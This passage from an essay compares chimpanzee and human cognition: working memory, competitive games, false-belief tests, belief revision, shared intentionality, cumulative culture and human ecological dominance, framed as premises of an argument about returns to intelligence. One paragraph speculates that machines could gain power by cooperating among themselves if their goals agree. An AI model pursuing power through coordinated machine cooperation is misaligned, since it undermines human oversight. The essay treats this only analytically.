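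Practice therefore seems to explain the difference at five numerals but not at eight or nine. But the comparison is between one exceptional chimpanzee and fairly ordinary people. The psychologist Elizabeth Brannon, quoted in Society for Science's *Primate memory showdown*, thought the tests as a whole showed "a major qualitative similarity" between the species.

Matsuzawa suspects that human ancestors gave up some of this memory to make room for language. A related idea is that people do badly because they can't help thinking about what the numerals mean. Roberts and Quillinan tested this by replacing the numerals with colours, arrows and made-up symbols. Players should have done better if the idea were right, but they got about 10% fewer items right. The symbols were less familiar than numerals, though, so the result doesn't rule the idea out.

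### Guessing what a rival will do

The Kyoto chimpanzees have also outdone people at a simple competitive game. *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions* (Martin, Bhui and colleagues, 2014) describes the game, in which two chimpanzees at touchscreens each chose Left or Right. The Matcher won food if the choices were the same, and the Mismatcher won if they differed.

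Game theory predicts how often each player should choose each side. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. Suppose a match on Left gives the Matcher three times the reward of a match on Right, and the Mismatcher chooses Right a fraction *q* of the time. The Matcher can expect 3(1 − *q*) from choosing Left and *q* from choosing Right. If these amounts differ, the Matcher will always pick the better side, and the Mismatcher can exploit that. They are equal when *q* is 0.75, so the Mismatcher should choose Right three quarters of the time, even though only the Matcher's rewards have changed.

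In three games with different rewards, the theory predicted that Mismatchers would choose Right 50%, 75% and 80% of the time. The chimpanzees did so 50%, 73% and 79% of the time. Martin and colleagues also gave the third game to people in Japan and in Bossou, Guinea. On average, people's choices were 13.5 percentage points from equilibrium, and the chimpanzees' were 2. The chimpanzees played more rounds, but their choices were still closer to equilibrium in their first 400 rounds, the number the people played.

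The chimpanzees seem to have done well because they adjusted more strongly to their opponent's recent choices. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the main result, because the analysis left out the quarter of chimpanzee sessions in which an animal strongly favoured one side. The two species also played under different conditions. The chimpanzees were mothers and their offspring playing for food, while the people were strangers who could not talk to each other.

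Playing close to equilibrium doesn't require much understanding. A random number generator that picked Right 80% of the time would fit the theory perfectly. The result is good evidence that chimpanzees can track a rival closely, but not that they could plan a campaign. Tracking rivals must help in a society where animals compete for rank.

### What apes know about other minds

A stricter test of theory of mind is whether an animal can tell that someone else believes something false. The review *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes the classic version for children. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it. Most children get this right from about age four.

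Apes can't answer in words, so Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016) recorded where they looked, a method psychologists had developed for infants too young to talk (Bugnyar 2017, *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*). Forty chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans watched a film in which a man saw someone in an ape costume hide in one of two haystacks. While the man was away, the costumed figure moved to the other haystack and then left. Of the 30 apes that looked at either haystack as the man came back, 20 looked first at the one where he wrongly believed the figure to be. In a second film, about a stolen stone hidden in a box, 17 of 22 looked first at the box where the man wrongly believed the stone to be. If the apes had looked at random, a result at least as lopsided would occur about 10% of the time for the first film and 2% for the second.

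*Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues, 2017) reached a similar conclusion from how apes helped a person, in a test that human one-year-olds pass. But the apes may have followed a rule such as "people go back to where they last saw a thing", without any idea of what a belief is. Apes have not passed a test as demanding as the one with Sally.

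Recognising that someone is ignorant may be easier than recognising a false belief. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, tested three male bonobos, Nyota, Kanzi and Teco. Each watched an experimenter hide food under one of three cups while a partner sat behind a barrier. The partner could see where the food went only in trials where the barrier had a window. He then waited ten seconds and asked aloud where the food was. If the partner found the food, the bonobo got it.

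Each bonobo did 24 trials of each kind. When the partner had not seen the food, they pointed sooner, and the odds of pointing were about three and a half times as high. Catherine Crockford, who studies wild chimpanzees, told Michigan Public (2025) that at least two of the three bonobos showed the effect.

Two replies appeared within months. Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, argues that the bonobos may have learned which behaviour got them food. On this account, they had learned in earlier trials that a partner who saw the food hidden would find it without help, so they had no reason to point. When the partner hadn't seen it hidden and had to guess among three cups, they got food only a third of the time unless they pointed. Townrow and Krupenye had checked for learning during the test and found no sign of it, but the bonobos could have learned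 before the test began. Tauzin adds that apes did not adapt their pointing to what their partner knew in a larger study that gave them no chance to practise, while human infants did in a similar study.

In *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, Royka and Santos (2025) accept that the bonobos meant to influence their partner, but not that they thought of him as ignorant. A prisoner chained up in a dungeon with the key outside the window would bang on the glass and point to the key for any passer-by, with no idea what that person knew. Royka and Santos suggest that a better test would be whether a bonobo is surprised when an ignorant person picks the right hiding place out of fifty on the first try.

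Together, these studies make it hard to argue that apes see others as mere moving objects, but they do not settle whether apes think about minds as people do or use good rules for predicting behaviour.

### Changing their minds for a reason

Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, tested whether chimpanzees change their minds in response to better evidence, an ability some philosophers have regarded as uniquely human. They ran five experiments at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda, with 15 to 23 chimpanzees in each, according to Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds. Why Can't We?*. A chimpanzee got a clue about which container held food and chose one. It then got a second clue that favoured another container and could choose again. Seeing the food was a strong clue, and hearing it rattle was a weak one.

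Suppose that seeing food in one of two containers makes that container nine times as likely as the other to hold the food, and that hearing a rattle from one makes it twice as likely. An animal that sees food in A and then hears a rattle from B should stay with A, because the odds favour A by 9 to 2. If it hears the rattle from A first and then sees food in B, the odds favour B by 9 to 2 and it should switch. According to Nautilus, the chimpanzees made the rational choice two or three times as often as the other one, or 67% to 75% of the time.

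*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), an abstract for a conference talk, describes a harder experiment with 22 animals. After a chimpanzee chose a container because it rattled, the experimenter took out either a stone, which explained the noise, or a leaf, which didn't. In a visual version, the animal chose after seeing food through blurry glass. The experimenter then revealed a screen that either had a picture of an apple stuck to it or was clear. Chimpanzees changed their choice more often after seeing the stone or the picture, which removed the reason for the first choice but gave no reason to think the food was anywhere else.

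In another experiment covered in the talk, each chimpanzee chose a container, with or without evidence, and then watched a competitor choose the other one. The chimpanzee could tell whether the competitor had seen evidence, but not what the evidence was. Chimpanzees changed their choice more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only the chimpanzees had it. A difference that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time, so this result is much less secure than the others.

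Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* that the behaviour is hard to explain without "some notion of reflection". But a program could do the same without thinking about its own thinking, by keeping a score for each container and subtracting the points for a rattle when a stone came out. It would have to remember which clue each point came from, which is already more than most people would have expected of a chimpanzee. Schleihauf thinks the remaining difference is that people "give and ask for reasons", which lets them correct one another.

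### The case for a deep difference

Darwin wrote that human minds differ from those of the higher animals in degree and not in kind. In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued that he was wrong. They accept that many animals notice relations between things they can see, such as one being larger than another, but they believe only humans can reason about relations between relations.

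For example, a subject sees two identical shoes and has to choose between two identical cups and a cup with a spoon. The cups don't look like the shoes, so to choose them the subject has to notice that the items in each pair are the same. Analogies such as "a key is to a lock as a tin opener is to a tin" also depend on comparing relations. Penn and colleagues thought that this one ability underlies language, theory of mind and the understanding of hidden causes, and that animals manage without it by relying on what they can perceive.

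Critics of Penn and colleagues pointed to Sarah, a chimpanzee who had learned to use plastic tokens as words. In 1981 her trainers reported that she could complete analogies, including one about a tin opener. Penn and colleagues answered that she might have used simpler strategies, such as matching how many features differed within each pair. In 2011 Joël Fagot and Roger Thompson reported that, after thousands of trials, six of 29 baboons had learned to match pairs by whether the items in each pair were the same. If so, the ability isn't wholly beyond other primates. But a child who understands the question can do it almost at once, and learning speed may be a better measure of the gap than whether an animal ever succeeds.

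Chimpanzees also learn symbols more slowly than children do. Matsuzawa reports that the young chimpanzee Ai needed 57 daily sessions to learn signs for eight objects, and the two others who started with her needed 83 and 104. Toddlers can pick up several words a day without formal training. The Kyoto chimpanzees also did worse than people at imitation and at matching things across senses, according to *Symbolic representation of number in chimpanzees* (2009).

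In *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, Read, Manrique and Walker (2021) propose that a deep difference between chimpanzee and human thought has a simpler cause in working memory, which is what a mind can hold and use at once. They estimate its capacity at about two items in chimpanzees, give or take one, and seven in people, give or take two. They think the extra room makes possible new kinds of thought, such as putting one idea inside another.

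A few more items could make a large difference because the number of pairs to compare grows faster than the number of items, from one pair with two items to 21 with seven. If the account is right, a modest increase in a single quantity changed what minds could do, and the returns argument depends on that kind of effect.

Both estimates of working memory capacity are uncertain. Read and colleagues mention another estimate that puts human capacity at four, because the figure of seven reflects the use of memory tricks. The chimpanzee figure was first inferred from how well different animals crack nuts. In a 2019 experiment, 13 zoo chimpanzees searched a set of boxes for food without going back to ones they had already opened. The best of them remembered at least four boxes, and one young animal remembered more than seven, according to The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably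 similar to our own*. If both species could hold four items, there would be no difference to explain. But the chimpanzee figure of four came from the best animals, and a box that stays in view is easier to remember than an idea, so some difference in capacity probably remains.

### Whether the tests are fair

Captivity can raise or lower apes' test results. At Bossou in Guinea, wild chimpanzees spend four or five years learning from their elders how to crack nuts with stones. Captive chimpanzees may not get that chance. But Kanzi, one of the three bonobos who pointed for an ignorant partner, grew up among people and was famous for communicating with symbols, so the three can hardly represent wild bonobos. The apes in the 2007 battery fell in between. They lived in sanctuaries, in about the richest surroundings available to captive apes, and had known people since they were young.

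The use of human testers is a more serious problem, because in the social tasks the children read the signals of their own species while the apes had to read those of another. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with the same tasks found no significant difference between human and ape partners. They also measured how readily each subject approached new people and objects, and found that the children were shyer than the apes.

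Herrmann and colleagues themselves note, however, that dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones. Dogs have far smaller brains than chimpanzees, but people have bred them to live in human company. The social half of the battery must therefore partly measure how at ease an animal is with humans, as well as how well it understands them. Chimpanzees also tend to do better when they compete than when they cooperate, as Martin and colleagues point out, and they faced a rival in few of the battery's tasks.

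The chimpanzees in the battery were also four times as old as the children, at ten years on average, so they had had longer to learn how objects behave. Ten-year-old children would presumably have outscored them easily, but it would have been impossible to tell how much of that lead came from school. Toddlers are the right comparison for studying the abilities children have before they start school, but adults matter more for explaining the difference in power between the species.

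Chimpanzees match humans of different ages on different tests. On the physical half of the battery, they resemble children of two and a half. Read and colleagues put their working memory at the level of a four- or five-year-old, while SEED Lab's *New study on chimpanzee working memory* reports that one of the scientists behind the box-searching study compared his chimpanzees to seven-year-olds. Ayumu beats human adults at recalling eight or nine numerals shown briefly.

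### From test scores to power

The gap is therefore uneven. Chimpanzees are close to young children at keeping track of objects and comparing quantities, and can weigh simple evidence about where food is. They are well behind at copying a solution, learning symbols and finding causes they can't see. Premise 1 looks right on the first group of tests but wrong on the second. An average over both would depend on how many tasks of each kind the psychologists happened to include. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, a review of the field, rejects the idea of "one cognition".

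Even on one task, the size of the gap depends on how the scores are compared. Children scored 85% at finding a reward by its noise and chimpanzees 61%, so the children did 1.4 times as well. But if guessing alone would give 50%, the children got 70% of the way from chance to a perfect score and the chimpanzees 22%, so the children got more than three times as far. The difficulty of the test matters just as much. Practised people match the chimpanzee Ayumu when there are five numerals to remember, but fall far short of him when there are nine.

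No rule connects these differences in test scores to differences in power. As Russell told Kelly, a good memory for digits has not helped chimpanzees. The toddlers in the battery could not have fed themselves for a week, and they scored no better than chimpanzees on physical cognition. But in a few years they will be able to read, and some may become engineers. The tests recorded what each subject could do on one occasion, usually alone and within minutes. Human power depends much more on what people can go on to learn and how many others they can learn it from.

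## What shared intentionality and cumulative culture explain

The toddlers in the Primate Cognition Test Battery were furthest ahead of the apes at learning from other people. Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who helped create the battery, thinks this reflects the main mental difference between the species. He argues that humans evolved shared intentionality, the capacity to form joint goals and attention with others, with each person knowing that the others share them.

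If he is right, premise 3 of the returns argument is true in a different sense than usual. A change in the brain made humans powerful, but mainly by helping them think and act together. It did less to improve each person's ability to solve problems alone.

### From pairs to whole societies

According to *Human thinking, shared intentionality, and egocentric biases*, Tomasello starts from abilities he credits to apes: working out causes, predicting what others will do and judging their own certainty. He calls these abilities individual intentionality because apes use them to get things for themselves, often in competition with others.

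The next step was cooperation in pairs. Tomasello (2022), in *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans*, suggests that at some point early humans had to find food together or starve. Anyone who cooperated badly would have struggled to find partners, so selection favoured good cooperators. They came to treat a hunt as something that "we" intend to do. *Emergence of Shared Intentionality Is Coupled to the Advance of Cumulative Culture* contrasts this with intending to do something oneself because someone else is doing it.

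Partners with a joint goal also need joint attention. For two hunters to attend jointly to a deer, each must see it, know that the other sees it, and know that the other knows they see it too.

In a later step, people extended these skills from pairs to whole groups. Members of a group came to share languages, norms and institutions, and could cooperate with people they had never met. For example, a shopkeeper accepts a stranger's banknote because she expects everyone else to accept it too.

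Teaching connects the theory to technology. A woman showing a child how to tie a net must notice whether the child is attending to the knot, and the child must realise that the demonstration is for the child's benefit. *The SocialAI school* explains that, for Tomasello, such skills let people learn their culture, improve it and teach it to others.

The theory places the first step as late as 400,000 years ago, according to *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*. By then hominid brains had grown to most of their modern size. The date is hard to test because bones and stone tools reveal little about how people thought of their partners.

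### What apes and children do with a partner

Tomasello's case rests on experiments that put apes and young children in much the same situation. In one, he and a colleague let them watch a video beside a person. Both chimpanzees and children tended to stay closer to someone who had watched the video with them. But if the person had glanced at them just as it started, only the children moved closer still. The children could tell from the glance that the person knew they were watching together, but this shared knowledge didn't seem to matter to the chimpanzees.

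Chimpanzees also differ from children in how they arrange to work together. In an experiment based on a game called the Stag Hunt, two chimpanzees were each eating raisins when bananas appeared nearby. Getting the bananas took both animals, and whoever left the raisins lost them. If the raisins are worth 1 and a share of the bananas is worth 4, leaving is the better choice only if the chance that the partner comes too is above one in four. The chimpanzees could have coordinated with a call or gesture, but they never did so before leaving. One set off and the other followed, which worked less well when a barrier made it hard for them to see each other. Children in the same position often talked to each other first.

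In another test, by Felix Warneken and colleagues, an adult played four games with 18-month-old children and three young chimpanzees, then suddenly stopped for no reason. The children tried to bring the adult back into the game, while the chimpanzees ignored the adult and tried to reach the goal alone.

The two species also behave differently once there is something to share. When two chimpanzees worked together for food and one got its reward halfway through, that one nearly always took the food and left. Children in that position kept going until their partner had a reward too. In a 2011 experiment by Katharina Hamann and colleagues, three-year-olds shared toys more equally when they had worked together to get them than when they got the toys without working. Chimpanzees let a partner have food about equally often in both cases.

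### Evidence against a sharp divide

Chimpanzees are better partners than these results suggest. They hunt monkeys in groups, taking account of what the other hunters are doing. In experiments Tomasello himself reports, they opened a door to let in a partner they needed, and chose the more effective of two potential partners. Most of them handed a partner the right tool for its half of a task. Chimpanzees and bonobos also moved out from behind a barrier so that a partner could see what they were doing, and did so less when competing.

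Chimpanzees sometimes try to persuade a reluctant partner. *When and how do non-human great apes communicate to support cooperation?* describes a classic experiment in which two chimpanzees had to pull a heavy box together. When one refused, the other reached out to it or took hold of its shoulder.

Heesen, Bangerter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Potential evidence of reengagement attempts following interruptions of a triadic social game* that Warneken's three chimpanzees were only about three or four years old. The researchers used a garden hose to play tug-of-war with 23 apes, then let go. More than 60% of the adult chimpanzees and bonobos signalled to the person on their first trial. Infant bonobos rarely did so, and never on their first trial.

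Age therefore explains only part of the earlier result, because children try to restart a game at 18 months and bonobos aged two to four rarely do. The apes were also playing with people, but when other researchers gave two bonobos an object, each preferred to play with it alone, and neither tried to bring back a partner who had lost interest.

Tomasello also doubts that wanting a game to continue amounts to feeling committed to it. Children who break a commitment may apologise or ask permission, and they protest when someone else breaks one. He would accept similar behaviour in apes as evidence of commitment, but admits it would be hard to recognise in animals without language. This makes his claim about commitment difficult to disprove.

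Tomasello has stronger evidence from communication. *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) mentally represent collaboration?*, a 2025 study, calls the evidence on re-engaging partners mixed and suggests that apes are most likely to communicate when one partner knows something the other needs to know. Alicia Melis and Tomasello had set up that situation. One chimpanzee could see which of two boxes held the tools both needed, but only its partner could reach them. The first chimpanzee often stood near the right box but never slapped it or reached towards it, and at first its partner chose at random. This fits poorly with the bonobos that pointed out hidden food to a person who didn't know where it was, unless apes communicate more readily with people than with each other.

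In most respects, therefore, ape and human cooperation seem to differ in degree. Apes can understand what a partner is doing and needs, but they seldom tell it anything useful. They are also choosier about partners. *What's Yours Is Mine* (2026) notes that children of two or three will cooperate with strangers, whereas gorillas typically cooperate only with individuals they know. Willingness to cooperate with strangers may matter more for human power than any skill at working in pairs, since no city or army could work if people cooperated only with acquaintances.

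### The three-stage puzzle box

Cooperation helps technology to accumulate only if people also learn from one another. Dean, Kendal and colleagues tested this with a three-stage box in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012). Sliding a door released a piece of carrot. Pressing a button let the door slide further and released some apple, and turning a dial then released grapes. Children received stickers instead, which got bigger and more attractive at each stage.

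Dean and colleagues gave the box to groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys, and three- and four-year-old children. After 30 hours, one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third and last stage, and four more had reached the second. After 53 hours, two capuchins had reached the second stage and none had reached the third. The children had only two and a half hours, but 15 of 35 reached the third stage. Chimpanzees in four other groups did little better, although the experimenters had taught one female in each group the whole solution.

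The children also helped each other. Dean and colleagues counted 23 cases in which one child told another what to do and 215 in which a child gave away a sticker. They saw no teaching or gifts of food among the chimpanzees or capuchins. The table shows how many children had each kind of support.

| Stage reached | Children | Taught by another child | Mostly copied others' actions | Given a sticker | No support |
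|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 15 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 0 |

None of the 11 children without support reached the last stage, while 15 of the other 24 did. The results gave little evidence for rival explanations, such as stronger animals monopolising the box or the animals being content with carrots. Dean and colleagues concluded that teaching, imitation and generosity made the difference. They could not see how another factor could explain why the children who received help did better, but time spent at the box might, since a child who stayed longer would have had more practice as well as more advice and gifts.

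In *Skills and motivations underlying children’s cumulative cultural learning*, Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues later gave children the box without social support, a comparison that had been missing. Some still reached the last stage, so children don't need help to succeed, though it may make success more likely. A purely social explanation has trouble accounting for this, because nearly all the chimpanzees failed to solve the same task in 30 hours with company. At least part of the difference on this task must be in individual problem-solving.

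Teaching and imitation also seem less necessary than Dean and colleagues thought. In *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, Zwirner and Thornton (2015) asked chains of people to build baskets that could carry as much rice as possible. Baskets improved along the chain as much when people could only examine finished ones as when they could watch others build or receive lessons, although teaching produced sturdier baskets. However, people can see fairly clearly how a basket was made by looking at it, which is not true of a medicine or a steel blade.

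The primatologist Victoria Horner, quoted in Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, thought chimpanzees had "the right elements in place". She expected cumulative culture to be extremely rare in other species, but did not think the experiment had shown that chimpanzees lack it entirely.

### Animals that learn what they could not invent

Some researchers use "cumulative culture" loosely, for any skills that improve as individuals add to what they have learned from others. A stricter definition includes only skills that no individual could invent. Other researchers argued that apes could never reach this stricter kind, because each ape reinvents its group's techniques for itself, with only loose guidance from others. They called the set of techniques an ape can invent its "zone of latent solutions". As evidence, they cited captive apes that had started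 cracking nuts without ever seeing it done.

Two experiments published on the same day in March 2024 challenged this view. The first, *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024), tested 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia with a kind of vending machine. To get peanuts from it, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer against a spring, hold it open and put the ball in. No chimpanzee worked this out in three months, though about 75 balls lay around each machine. The experimenters then trained one female in each of the two groups.

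Within two months, 14 other chimpanzees had learned the skill, each after watching at least nine successes. Chimpanzees that had watched more often learned sooner. By the lowest plausible estimate, ten viewings made an average female learn more than five times as fast as one who had seen none. However, one chimpanzee, Maggie, never learned it despite watching 289 successes.

The conditions changed between the two phases, which weakens the comparison a little. The experimenters moved the machine to the edge of the enclosure and handed out the peanuts themselves, which may have drawn more attention to it. They also leave open whether the chimpanzees copied the actions or mainly learned which objects mattered. But 66 animals failed for three months and 14 succeeded within two, so watching others is very likely what helped.

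The second experiment, in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024), used a box that a bee could open only by pushing a blue tab aside and then a red one. Pushing the blue tab brought no reward. Three colonies had closed boxes for 12 or 24 days and never opened one. Even the bees being trained would not push the blue tab until the researchers put sugar under it. Yet five of 15 untrained bees learned both steps from trained bees, without ever being rewarded for the first.

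All five bees had partners that squeezed past both tabs in one movement. A bee following closely behind would have made nearly the same movement, so it may have learned the sequence without imitating anything in the usual sense. Bridges and colleagues also can't rule out that one bee in a million would solve the box alone. Still, if bumblebees can learn from others what they don't discover for themselves, this ability can't explain why humans have cities and bumblebees don't.

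In both experiments, people supplied the invention by training the first animal. In *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture*, Gunasekaram, Battiston and colleagues used genetics to investigate whether wild chimpanzees have built on each other's inventions. Chimpanzees make most of their tools from sticks and stems, which rot and leave hardly any archaeological record. But young females move to new communities when they mature, and their descendants' genes show which populations this migration once connected.

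The team compared these connections with foraging techniques at 35 sites across Africa. Some techniques need a set of tools. In the Congo region, for example, chimpanzees dig a tunnel to a termite nest with a strong stick, then pull a plant stem through their teeth to make a brush-tipped probe. The University of Zurich's *"Genetic Time Machine" Reveals Complex Chimpanzee Cultures* reports that these toolsets had the strongest links to past migration, as one would expect if chimpanzees rarely invented them and mostly learned them from newcomers. Sites with a toolset also tended to be connected to sites with only its simpler parts, which suggests that chimpanzees built the complex versions from the simple ones.

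This evidence is indirect, since nobody saw the techniques spread, and connected populations may also have similar food and surroundings. Gunasekaram and colleagues also found only a few instances of chimpanzee cumulative culture, which they describe as "incipient".

### Why chimpanzee culture stays simple

Chimpanzees may accumulate little culture partly because they stick to methods that work. *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes* describes an experiment in which chimpanzees learned a laborious way to get a food token out of a box, then saw another chimpanzee use a quicker one. Only a small minority switched until the experimenters made the old method much more laborious, at which point most did. Afterwards, the majority could combine parts of both methods. This suggests that chimpanzees can improve on a technique but may need a strong reason to do so.

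Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, compared human culture with animal cultures and other kinds of inheritance, and found that neither accumulation nor accurate copying is unique to humans. Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) gives some of Morgan's examples. A young leafcutter ant queen carries a mouthful of her mother's fungus to her new nest, and ants have done this for so long that their fungus now differs genetically from wild fungus. Humpback whale songs become more complex as they spread between groups. But such changes eventually stop, while human culture seems able to keep developing in any direction, which Morgan and Feldman call open-endedness.

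They suggest that it depends on how people plan. Morgan's example is making breakfast for his sons. He has to get out the pots, combine the ingredients, cook them and serve the food, and each of these is a goal with steps of its own. Someone who can keep only three steps in mind can still carry out 27 actions if each step stands for three smaller ones and each of those for three more, and a further level would make it 81. An animal that could not nest goals this way would be limited to short sequences, however well it copied them.

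An entry on cumulative culture in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science mentions similar candidates, including the abilities to invent new goals and to reason by analogy. If one of these individual abilities explains why human culture keeps growing, the cultural account of human power depends on a difference in individual thinking, as Yudkowsky would expect.

This is still a hypothesis, and chimpanzees have some of the ability it requires. A chimpanzee that digs a tunnel and then makes a probe for it is carrying out one sequence of actions for the sake of another. Humans and chimpanzees would then differ in how deeply they can nest such sequences. That seems a modest difference in a single ability, but it would greatly increase what a culture can contain.

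### How many others an individual can learn from

Even a good learner needs someone to learn from. In *Hunter-Gatherer Inter-Band Interaction Rates*, Hill, Wood and colleagues (2014) estimated how many people hunter-gatherers meet in a lifetime. They asked Ache adults in Paraguay and Hadza adults in Tanzania about randomly chosen people of their own sex, including whether they had ever shared meat with them or watched them make a tool. The interviews covered 1,201 pairs.

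An Ache man could expect to see 302 different men make tools in his lifetime, and a Hadza man 395. A male chimpanzee in a typical community can expect to interact in any way with only about 21 other adult males. Hill and colleagues estimate that a hunter-gatherer's social world includes about a thousand people, counting women and children.

They attribute the difference to longer lives and to frequent visits between bands. Visiting seems the more basic cause. In a stable population, an adult who meets everyone will meet about twice as many adults as are alive at one time, because newcomers replace those who die. In a community with 11 adult males, the limit is about 22, and male chimpanzees already nearly reach it, so longer lives alone would hardly help them. Longer lives help people because someone who sees distant bands only now and then needs decades to meet everyone in them.

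Shared rituals did more than kinship to bring people together. Among the Ache, for instance, whoever cut a baby's umbilical cord or washed the newborn had a lasting bond with that child. Culture is therefore part of the reason humans have more social contacts than chimpanzees.

Hill and colleagues put their figures into the model that Henrich used for Tasmania. The table shows how a skill changes per generation under his equation, in units of *β*. A higher *α*/*β*, the ratio of copying losses to variation in results, means a harder skill.

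| | Number to learn from | Easy skill (*α*/*β* = 3) | Medium skill (*α*/*β* = 5) | Hard skill (*α*/*β* = 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male chimpanzee | 21 | +0.6 | −1.4 | −3.4 |
| Ache man | 302 | +3.3 | +1.3 | −0.7 |
| Hadza man | 395 | +3.6 | +1.6 | −0.4 |

In the model, chimpanzees keep the easy skill but lose the medium one, while hunter-gatherers improve at both. Neither group can keep the hard one. The model favours chimpanzees by assuming that they copy as well as people do. It also favours people by assuming that they can pick out and imitate the best of several hundred toolmakers, some of whom they may have watched only once.

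By the same equation, chimpanzees would need about 83 others to learn from to keep the medium skill, four times the 21 they have. They could also keep it with those 21 if they reduced their copying losses by 28%. A fairly small improvement in learning can therefore have the same effect as having four times as many others to learn from, so even the model that anthropologists use to stress population size allows small cognitive changes to have large effects.

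The dispute over Tasmania showed that it is uncertain whether real societies follow the model. *Cultural selection shapes network structure* notes that in some other models the effect of population size works through population density or depends on the environment. Birdsong gives some support for an effect of population size, though a shrinking range of songs is different from the loss of a skill such as canoe-making. *The effect of habitat health and environmental change on cultural diversity*, a 2025 review, reports that Dupont's larks in small populations sing a smaller range of songs and that island birds often have simpler songs than their mainland relatives.

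Technology is also difficult to measure. *Complexity and technological evolution* criticises researchers for taking it as established that technology becomes steadily more complex. One study they rely on counted outstanding contributions in eleven academic fields over time. The count shows that discoveries multiplied, but not that any particular tool became more complex.

More contact isn't always better, either, because people who can all see each other's solutions may copy the first good one and stop looking. Groups that meet only occasionally can find different solutions and combine them later. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* reports that partly connected groups like these do better in experiments and simulations, and that hunter-gatherer camps are organised in a similar way. The BaYaka of central Africa use 32 medicinal plants in one study area, but no individual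 there knew all of them. Gorillas use nine of these plants and chimpanzees use six.

### A change in minds or in social life

Some anthropologists think social life changed first. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, argue that hominids gradually adopted the way of life still found among hunter-gatherers, who live with unrelated people, divide up their work and move often between camps. They argue that teaching, accurate copying and the other mental skills behind culture then evolved because they were useful in such a society. On this account, the first cause of human power was a new way of getting food, and the brain changed in response.

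Anyone who argues that a change in minds came first has to explain why it happened in humans and not in chimpanzees. *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* points out that natural selection doesn't act on future benefits, so the benefits people get from cooperation today don't explain why their ancestors first became more cooperative. Tomasello answers that those ancestors had to forage together or starve, but this explanation also puts a change in circumstances before the change in minds.

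The order matters less for the returns argument than it may seem to, because whatever started the process, the difference is now in the brain as well as in society. Tomasello and Malinda Carpenter observed three young chimpanzees raised by people and never saw them hold up an object to show it to someone. Human children do this from about the age of one. Living among people did not give the chimpanzees a human interest in sharing attention. A child from any society, by contrast, can grow up in another and learn its language and skills.

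The size of that difference is uncertain, but most of the evidence suggests it is small. Apes can recruit a partner, hand it the right tool and learn a difficult sequence by watching. They mainly lack the inclination to inform others, the patience to keep improving a technique and perhaps the ability to nest one goal inside another. If such small changes eventually led to writing and engineering, they are a good example of what the returns argument describes.

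Shared intentionality and cumulative culture explain the chimpanzee-to-human gap better than they predict what the next small change would do. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes a model by Denton and colleagues in which several barriers block cumulative culture, which would explain why it is so rare. A species that has passed all but one of the barriers may change enormously when it passes the last. Most of the effect then comes from what was already in place, such as hands that can make tools, long lives and neighbouring groups to learn from. Another change of the same size need not have a comparable effect unless it also removes a barrier.

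Shared intentionality also suggests that machines could advance by cooperating better, which is not the kind of advance people usually imagine for them. Human ancestors gained by cooperating better than other apes, which told each other very little. A machine would face people who already cooperate in their millions, so being a slightly better partner would gain it much less. Machines might gain more if many of them could work together without the misunderstandings, rivalry and cheating that limit human organisations. That would depend on their goals agreeing, which good communication would not guarantee.

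## What species dominance is and how much of it is due to cognition

Premise 2 of the returns argument is that humans are vastly more powerful than chimpanzees. Ecology can show how powerful humans are, and the premise is worth checking because humans rank below worms, fish or cattle by several common measures of success. The argument is about species dominance, which means a species' power over other species and environments. A species can be numerous or have a large total mass without having any such power.

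### Numbers, weight and control

*The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates the mass of carbon in every major group of living things. The table combines these estimates with newer figures for mammals, ants, movement and land use.

| Measure | What leads | Where humans stand |
|---|---|---|
| Number of individuals | Bacteria, or nematode worms among animals | 8 billion, with 2.5 million ants for each person |
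| Weight of carbon, all life | Plants, 450 billion tonnes | 0.06 billion tonnes, against 70 billion for bacteria and 0.012 billion for ants |
| Body weight, mammals only | Cattle, 38% of the total | 36%, against 5% for all wild mammals |
| Body weight moved in a year | Fish, 30,000 billion tonne-kilometres | 4,000 billion, against about 100 billion for all wild land animals |
| Land used | Humans | 84 of 132 million square kilometres |
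| Plant growth on land taken | Humans, as a single species | 19% of what would grow without them |
| Extinctions | Humans, among living animals | Helped cause the loss of about half of all large land mammal species |
| Control over other species' futures | Humans | No rival |

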